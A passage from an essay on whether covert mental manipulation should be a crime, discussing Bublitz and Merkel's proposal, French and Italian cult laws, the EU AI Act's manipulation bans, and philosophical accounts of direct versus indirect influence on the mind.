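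Whether the crime should require harm is more contentious. Ligthart contrasts Bublitz and Merkel's right with a proposal by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, who would protect people only from unauthorised, direct manipulation of neural signals that causes physical or psychological harm. Their proposal would not cover secretly making someone happier or more empathetic. Bublitz's later account of mental integrity covers substantial changes to mental functioning even if they are improvements. That is reasonable for a human right, but many liberals think the state should punish people only for harming others. Bublitz and Merkel could reply that losing control of one's own mind is itself a harm. This is somewhat convincing for the competitor who signs away his company, but much less so for a man who is made slightly more cheerful for an afternoon.

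A workable offence would presumably also require intention. German law punishes only intentional acts unless a statute provides otherwise. A landlord whose faulty boiler leaks carbon monoxide may badly confuse his tenants, but he is not manipulating them. Human rights law can be less strict about intention. As Ligthart points out, a right that covered only intended changes would not protect offenders from depression or lethargy as side effects of compulsory drugs to reduce their sex drive.

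### Why not let victims sue?

The online shop illustrates Bublitz and Merkel's worry that compensation alone deters too little. Its subliminal images may earn it a few extra euros from each of thousands of people. Few customers will find out, and fewer will sue over such a small sum. The shop can pay every successful claimant and still make a profit.

Like English negligence law, a model European code that Bublitz and Merkel cite requires an illness. It counts harm to mental health as personal injury only if it amounts to a medical condition. They regard the American tort of emotional distress as perhaps the widest claim for purely mental harm, but doubt that American tort law can be exported to Europe. They find that mental manipulation does not seem to be an issue in tort law anywhere.

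Their argument leaves out regulatory fines. A regulator can fine the shop far more than it earned, without sending anyone to prison or waiting for a customer to notice. For large-scale commercial manipulation, this is probably better than a lawsuit or a criminal trial. It is a poor response to the manager in the conference room or the hacker with access to a brain implant, who each attack one person and may not run a regulated business.

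### Laws made for cults

One existing offence resembles the one Bublitz and Merkel propose. Article 223-15-2 of the French criminal code, enacted in 2001, punishes anyone who fraudulently abuses another person's ignorance or weakness and so leads that person to do something seriously harmful to themselves. It protects minors and people who are especially vulnerable, for example because of age or illness. As enacted, it also protected people in a state of "psychological or physical subjection" caused by serious or repeated pressure or by techniques that impair judgement.

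They also cite two proposals, neither of which became law. In 1999, a Swiss commission proposed punishing anyone who repeatedly and systematically acts on another person, physically or psychologically, to impair their capacity for autonomous judgement or make them dependent. A Swedish commission found that the law gave too little protection against "improper influence" and proposed making it an offence.

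All three texts came out of worries about cults and deal mostly with pressure on vulnerable people, often over a long period. They therefore support punishing those who exploit weaknesses, but they offer less support for an offence that covers a single secret dose or a hacked electrode. The Swiss proposal would not have covered a single dose, because it required repeated acts.

In 2000 the French National Assembly passed a bill that included an offence of "mental manipulation", but after protests from churches and civil libertarians, the Senate replaced it with the narrower offence of abusing weakness.

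### Italy's drifting mine

The strongest evidence against a broad offence comes from Italy. Article 603 of its 1930 criminal code defined *plagio* as bringing a person under one's power so as to reduce them to total subjection, and punished it with five to fifteen years in prison.

In 1968 a court in Rome convicted the writer Aldo Braibanti, a former anti-fascist partisan, for his influence over two young men. It sentenced him to nine years in prison, which an appeal court later reduced. One of the men, Giovanni Sanfratello, was an adult who had been living with Braibanti and told the court that he had done so freely. Sanfratello's family, who disapproved of the relationship and of Braibanti's ideas, had taken him away by force and put him in a psychiatric hospital, where doctors gave him electric shocks. Under Bublitz and Merkel's test, the forced electric shocks look much more like a crime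 than Braibanti's influence does.

Thirteen years later, Italy's constitutional court struck the offence down. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 9 aprile 1981* (1981) arose from a question that an investigating judge in Rome referred in November 1978, in a case against a priest accused of dominating young followers. The judges held that the offence violated the constitutional principle of legality, which requires a criminal statute to define what it prohibits. They found no reliable way to separate persuasion from suggestion, and pointed out that people can become psychologically dependent on a lover, a priest, a teacher or a doctor. They likened the provision to a drifting mine, because prosecutors could use it against almost any such relationship.

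Bublitz and Merkel offer starting points and principles rather than a finished statute, and they expect complaints about open-ended terms such as "negative interferences". They reply that no definition could settle every case in advance, and that lawyers routinely make abstract provisions more concrete as cases arise.

Ligthart defends vague thresholds in a similar way. The European Court of Human Rights has never exhaustively defined "private life", and it has gradually extended the ban on inhuman treatment to conduct the drafters did not have in mind. But his examples come from human rights law, where vagueness usually means that a state learns afterwards that it should have acted differently. If judges define a criminal offence case by case, the first defendant may go to prison without having known that the offence covered their conduct. In *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European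 Court allowed judges to clarify crimes gradually, but only if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the result.

This objection is stronger against some parts of the proposal than others. *Plagio* described a result, total subjection, and left the method almost completely open. Bublitz and Merkel specify methods, some of which are fairly definite. A jury can decide whether someone secretly put a drug in a drink or sent a current through an electrode without having to distinguish persuasion from suggestion. The Italian judges' criticism applies much more strongly to manipulation through words, and so to the idea of exploiting weaknesses. An offence limited to serious, non-consensual direct interventions could withstand that criticism, but it would leave out the subliminal images and much of the conduct that the French law covers.

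### What lawmakers have done since

France has nevertheless moved towards a broader offence. A law of 10 May 2024 added Article 223-15-3 to the criminal code, making it a crime to place or keep someone in a state of psychological or physical subjection. The offender must use serious or repeated pressure, or techniques capable of impairing the person's judgement. The subjection must also seriously damage the victim's health or lead them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The basic maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

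Under the 2001 offence, a prosecutor had to show that someone had abused a victim's subjection to bring about a harmful act. Now a prosecutor can instead show that the offender created the subjection and that the victim's health suffered. This comes close to punishing people for undermining mental control, and the victim need not have been vulnerable beforehand. Unlike the Italian offence, the French one specifies both the means and a serious result. But "techniques capable of impairing judgement" is still vague, and a court that disliked an unusual religious group could interpret it very broadly.

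The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans two practices that correspond quite closely to the two halves of Bublitz and Merkel's test, though this is not evidence that its drafters used the article. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

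The final text is broader than the proposal that Faraoni discussed in 2023, which banned only subliminal manipulation and the exploitation of age or disability. It is still narrower than Bublitz and Merkel's test. It covers only distorted behaviour, so a system that secretly altered someone's mood without affecting what they did would fall outside it. It also requires significant harm, which would probably exclude an AI system that only got people to buy more dessert. The bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them face administrative fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

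Bublitz told the UOC in 2025 that the EU had struggled to separate persuasion from undue influence in the AI Act. His criteria were much like those of 2014: how much control and awareness people have, and whether an intervention exploits their weaknesses. He also said that the intervention's aims matter, which the earlier test does not mention. The French law and the AI Act were already in force when he raised the possibility of new offences with the UOC. Neither clearly covers the manager with the oxytocin, because he uses no AI system and needs his competitor's trust for only one afternoon.

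## Does the line between direct and indirect interventions hold?

Under Bublitz and Merkel's test, an intervention can be criminal whether or not it is direct, but they treat directness as the main sign that someone has lost mental control. They rely on the factual claim that people have less control over a drug or an electric current than over what they see and hear, and on the moral claim that this makes a direct intervention worse in kind than an indirect one with the same mental effect. Critics have attacked both claims, and one can accept the factual claim but reject the moral one.

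### Do people control what reaches them through the senses?

Bublitz and Merkel support the factual claim by saying that people can think about what they see and hear, and can "modify and process it" (quoted in Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2023, *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*). The philosopher Jesper Ryberg replies, according to Ligthart, that this is sometimes true, "but quite often it is not". He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast, automatic thinking that takes little effort. A shopper who reads "was €80, now €40" consciously perceives the label but may not notice how much the higher number changes her idea of a fair price.

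Neil Levy, another philosopher, agrees that influences through the senses often bypass people's reasoning. He adds that these influences cause far more injustice, harm and inequality than direct interventions do. He is probably right about the total, since many more people see advertisements than have electrodes in their brains. But we can't judge from the total how bad a single intervention is. Road accidents kill far more people than poisoners do, yet poisoning someone is worse than driving carelessly. Levy's comparison is more useful for deciding which problem a government should tackle first than for deciding which acts should be crimes.

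The factual claim also has exceptions in the other direction, because some direct interventions leave a person plenty of control. Zohny and colleagues describe an experiment in which three people played a game like Tetris with their brains linked. Two "senders" used a device to tell a "receiver" whether to rotate a falling block. The device stimulated the visual area of his brain, so that he saw a small burst of light. The senders sometimes sent false signals on purpose, so although the signals bypassed his eyes, the receiver still had to decide whether to believe them.

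They make the same point with three ways of making you believe that the Earth is flat. Someone could argue for it aloud, or a device could make you hear the same argument by stimulating your auditory cortex. In both cases you can consider the argument and reject it. A device could also stimulate your brain so that you came to believe the claim without considering it. You lose the chance to check the claim only in the third case, although the second method is just as direct.

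Directness is therefore an imperfect guide to control. This isn't a serious problem for Bublitz and Merkel, because their test is based on control itself. Directness also remains a fairly good guide in the cases they worry about, since an antidepressant slipped into someone's drink contains no message that he could assess.

### The calming spray and the green walls

Even if direct interventions usually leave less control, it is hard to say why they are worse. In his 2018 chapter *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas imagines a prison superintendent who wants to stop a series of attacks among prisoners. In one version, she releases a visible, scentless spray into the corridors, which reduces extreme aggressive impulses by changing activity in the brain. In the other, she paints the corridors a soothing green, and seeing the walls has the same effect. In both versions,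 she announces the measure in advance and it poses no health risk. Douglas expects most people to object to the spray, but he finds the walls innocuous.

One explanation is that the spray enters the prisoners' bodies. To test this, Douglas imagines another spray that stops a viral outbreak by making prisoners less infectious, without helping them recover. It intrudes on their bodies just as much, but he thinks most people would object to it less. Some of the objection to the calming spray must therefore concern its effect on the prisoners' minds, and the green walls have the same effect.

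Douglas then looks for a difference in how the two methods work. The spray doesn't engage the prisoners' reasoning the way a literature class meant to inspire empathy with victims would, but the walls don't give them a reason to be calm either. Prisoners see the colour and, Douglas assumes, an automatic process calms them. They can see both the spray and the paint, but they can't observe how either calms them. The walls are also no easier to resist. A prisoner could avoid the spray by wearing a gas mask all day and the walls by keeping his eyes shut, but if he looks at a green wall, he can't decide not to see green.

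Intention doesn't separate the cases either. Ligthart reports that some philosophers think changing an offender's mind on purpose is harder to justify than changing it as a foreseen side effect of imprisonment. But the superintendent intends to calm the prisoners whichever method she uses.

Bublitz and Merkel answer that people may paint their houses or design their shops as they like, even to influence visitors, because they are exercising an interest that the law protects. The law has to balance this interest against the visitors' interest in being left alone. Someone who secretly sprays oxytocin or holds a magnetic coil over another person's head is not normally exercising any such interest.

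Douglas considers a similar argument, which he credits to a conversation with Merkel, that the walls are within the superintendent's proper sphere of influence but the prisoners' brains are not. Douglas asks why their brains are outside it. If the reason is that a brain is part of a prisoner's body, the objection is again to bodily interference. If the reason is the way the spray changes the prisoner's mind, a defender of the argument must still explain what is wrong with changing minds in that way, and that explanation would make the appeal to spheres of influence unnecessary.

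This is a good reply to a moral argument but a weaker one to a legal argument, and Douglas says he is not discussing what the law should permit. A legislature can ban the spray because the ban would burden other people very little, whereas a ban on persuasive decoration would restrict every property owner. The legislature doesn't have to show that prisoners lose more control to the spray than to the paint. Bublitz and Merkel can keep their legal distinction on this basis, but they would have to give up the claim that direct interventions are always worse for the person affected.

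The example is also unusual. Douglas makes the paint as effective and as hard to avoid as the drug, which real paint is unlikely to be, and he says that comparing one pair of cases does not support general conclusions about all such interventions. He also notes that Bublitz and Merkel never say perception alone makes an intervention indirect. Their definition also requires psychological mechanisms to process what the person perceives, so they could treat a colour that works almost like a sedative as a borderline case.

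### What people have to put up with

Bublitz has continued to defend the distinction, including in a chapter called *Why Means Matter*. In a passage that Ligthart quotes, he argues that a right against interference with the mind can cover only what is unreasonable in a "highly cooperative, interactive, and communicative society". He thinks interventions that bypass mental control are unreasonable in this sense. People can easily live together without drugging one another. But living together does require them to constantly change one another's minds through the senses, so the law has to tolerate most of that influence, even when it is unwelcome.

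This argument explains the ordinary cases well. A corridor has to be some colour, but nobody has to release a drug into its air. The online shop also has no excuse for its subliminal images under this argument, because people can communicate without them.

Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, challenges a related defence of nudges, which holds that they only replace existing influences with similar ones. For example, a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, so it may as well put the salad first. Douglas imagines a cafeteria that instead sprays a safe drug into the air to give customers a mild desire for vegetables. He argues that if the defence excuses typical nudges, it excuses the drug too. Bublitz's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it depends on what people must do to live together, not on how similar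 two influences are.

Bublitz and Merkel also appeal to human dignity, saying that neuroscientific techniques can bypass a person's own perspective and reduce her to "an object of nature". They think direct interventions can be understood mainly as physical or electrochemical reactions, while explaining indirect ones requires mentioning what the person perceived and how her mind responded. But this difference doesn't show that only direct interventions offend dignity. A superintendent who chooses green paint purely for its sedative effect seems to treat the prisoners as objects about as much as one who uses the spray.

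### Can reasons do the work of directness?

Three recent accounts distinguish interventions by how they relate to the person's reasoning, rather than by their route into the mind. Two cases help to compare them. In the blog post *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, which is about his new book, Douglas (2026) imagines slipping a mood-lifting drug into the coffee of someone who is feeling down. The other case is a computer game that sells loot boxes, packages with random contents whose occasional prizes train players to keep buying.

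Zohny and colleagues think mental integrity is at stake when a neurotechnology bypasses people's reasoning in a way that reliably alienates them from their own mental states. By alienation they mean a sense of separation from one's thoughts or feelings, which may be distressing. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have reported such alienation during deep brain stimulation, although researchers disagree about how far the treatment causes it.

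The drugged coffee bypasses the man's reasoning, but he may not feel alienated if it just makes him feel better, whereas a player who despises her urge to buy another loot box may well feel alienated. If we extend Zohny and colleagues' account from neurotechnologies to games, it could therefore imply that the game violates mental integrity and the coffee doesn't. They could say that the man has still lost some autonomy. But alienation is a poor test for a criminal offence, because a skilful enough manipulator would leave his victim with no sense of it.

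In *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024), William Ratoff defines this right as the right to form attitudes in light of overt reasons, which influence a person without bypassing their awareness. The drug in the coffee infringes the right because it isn't a reason to be cheerful. A subliminal advertisement infringes it even if the hidden message contains an excellent reason to buy the product. Loot boxes presumably infringe it too, insofar as they train players rather than give them reasons.

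Ratoff's account handles these cases easily, but it also covers nudges and any advertising that doesn't offer reasons. That would include the green walls and the restaurant's poster of a dessert. Ratoff accepts this result and thinks it agrees with our moral intuitions. He is describing a moral right, and many small moral wrongs are legal. If a legislature based a criminal offence on his account, most shopkeepers would be guilty of it.

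Douglas's *Protecting Minds* adds a threshold. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), he thinks the right protects against actions that significantly alter a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons bearing on the change. If you believe it is raining because you can see rain, your belief will change when the rain stops. But the drug would lift the coffee drinker's mood whether or not he had anything to be cheerful about. Douglas thinks psychological influences such as subliminal images and loot boxes can also infringe the right.

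Whether the coffee does so depends on how significant the change is. Douglas suggests that this may depend on how important the mental state is, either because many other states depend on it or because the person identifies with it. A drug that weakened someone's attachment to a long-dead friend could then be a serious interference even if it changed little else in his life. Douglas is unsure whether later effects make the interference greater, for example if the man's better mood leads him to develop a passion for model trains over the following days. A criminal court would need to decide this, because a small change of mood could also lead someone to leave a job or a marriage.

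Douglas's account suits Bublitz and Merkel's project best of the three, since it treats hidden drugs and hidden images alike and leaves out trivial effects. But it doesn't obviously solve his own puzzle about the prison. The green walls change the prisoners' impulses considerably, and the colour isn't a reason to be calm. Douglas says the right covers only "some actions" that work in this way, so he doesn't have to condemn the walls, but he needs to excuse them on some ground other than the way they influence the prisoners. A report on his research project, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes a similar worry as the most important objection to a right to mental integrity, namely that it would condemn some widely accepted influences, including standard marketing techniques.

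### Directness as a matter of justification

Ligthart would consider directness at a later stage of the legal analysis. He argues against Ienca and Andorno, who would limit the right to mental integrity to direct and harmful interventions. The European Court of Human Rights already applies the right more broadly. It found that a publication had harmed a person's psychological integrity by printing defamatory statements and sexual photographs, and its case law also covers well-founded fear caused by threats. Words and pictures affect people indirectly, through the senses, so limiting the right to direct interventions would remove protection that people already have.

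Ligthart uses the same case law against the requirement of harm, because the court has applied the right in cases of damaged reputation without requiring damage to mental health. He also points out that indoctrination and re-education camps, which lawyers treat as standard examples of violations of freedom of thought, are indirect interventions.

Ligthart thinks directness matters when a state tries to justify what it has done. A state needs stronger reasons to perform surgery on someone without consent than to take a blood sample. Similarly, if brain stimulation leaves an offender less control than a compulsory course does, the state needs stronger reasons to impose it. He takes no position on whether direct interventions are morally worse. He isn't worried that the right would become too broad, because the state can still restrict a broad right, such as Germany's right to develop one's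 personality freely, which includes even feeding pigeons in the park.

This argument is convincing for human rights law, but it is only a weak objection to the 2014 test, which already covers some indirect interventions. It is a stronger objection to Merkel's later version, which mentioned only interventions that act directly on the brain. The argument is also hard to apply to criminal law. A state can defend an infringement by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim proportionately, but a man who drugs a business rival has no comparable defence. In a criminal statute, directness would have to be part of the offence itself or a reason for a heavier sentence.

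### Exploitation in place of manipulation

Freedom of thought is harder to define because the right is absolute. Several scholars have proposed that it forbids manipulation. Ligthart (2025), in *Enslaving Minds*, objects that manipulation can sometimes be justified, for example when a government nudges people into getting vaccinated, so an absolute right can't forbid it. The proposal also leaves out coercion, which can force people to change their thoughts without manipulating them.

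Ligthart suggests exploitation as a better criterion, because it is the central wrong behind the absolute ban on slavery. He borrows three conditions that the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic developed for modern slavery: the exploiter abuses a person's vulnerability, gains excessively at that person's expense, and does so over time. A highly addictive game that makes large profits while damaging its players' mental health and finances could meet all three. An app that used similar vulnerabilities to help people stop smoking probably would not, because any harm to its users would be small compared with the benefits.

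The condition about time is a problem because someone who secretly gives another person a love drug may do it only once, yet many people would see this as a clear violation of freedom of thought. Ligthart therefore suggests that duration might not be required for an infringement, but only make it worse.

Bublitz and Merkel's test also mentions exploitation, but it sets no condition on who gains or for how long. It can therefore cover a fortune-teller who cheats a bereaved man once, while Jovanovic's conditions would exclude her. But a requirement of excessive gain would help with cases that involve biases everyone has, since a cafeteria that puts its salad first hardly profits at the diner's expense.

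But Ligthart's idea of vulnerability is very broad. He suggests that someone who electrically alters another person's thoughts abuses that person's lack of control over the underlying brain activity. Everyone lacks that control, so if the lack counts as a weakness, every direct intervention exploits a weakness, and the two halves of Bublitz and Merkel's test are no longer distinct.

The proposals also differ over consent. The drafters of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights refused to limit its ban to "involuntary" servitude, because nobody should be able to "contract himself into bondage". Ligthart tentatively concludes that consent might likewise be irrelevant to severe exploitation of the mind. That partly conflicts with the positive side of mental self-determination, which lets people change their own minds by risky means. He also admits that judges can't identify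 excessive gain without weighing benefits against losses, which is awkward under an absolute right.

### Persuasion on a screen

Online persuasion works through the eyes and ears, so a law limited to direct interventions would not cover it. Ligthart places microtargeting, hypernudging and AI-driven persuasion in a grey area between coercion, which freedom of thought plausibly forbids, and rational persuasion, which it normally allows. He also includes dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards a choice, often by exploiting biases.

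The accounts based on reasons at least distinguish between cases in this area. If an AI system openly gives a user arguments that she can check, it engages her reasoning, even if it changes her mind. An advertising system that detects when she is sad and shows her something to buy may not engage her reasoning. Ligthart thinks repetition could matter, because constant advertisements aimed at people's passing emotions might slowly create a strong desire to buy and eventually damage their finances. Douglas goes further and holds that some familiar online influences already wrong the people who repeatedly encounter them. His claim is moral and would not by itself justify punishing anyone.

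Keese and Leiser, whose work Ligthart discusses, propose four factors for deciding when online manipulation infringes freedom of thought: whether the influence is hidden, whether it uses a vulnerable person's lack of power and information, how important the targeted thoughts are, and how often and for how long it occurs. They don't ask whether the influence is direct. They also doubt that consent should always excuse the manipulation, because people online have few opportunities to give meaningful consent.
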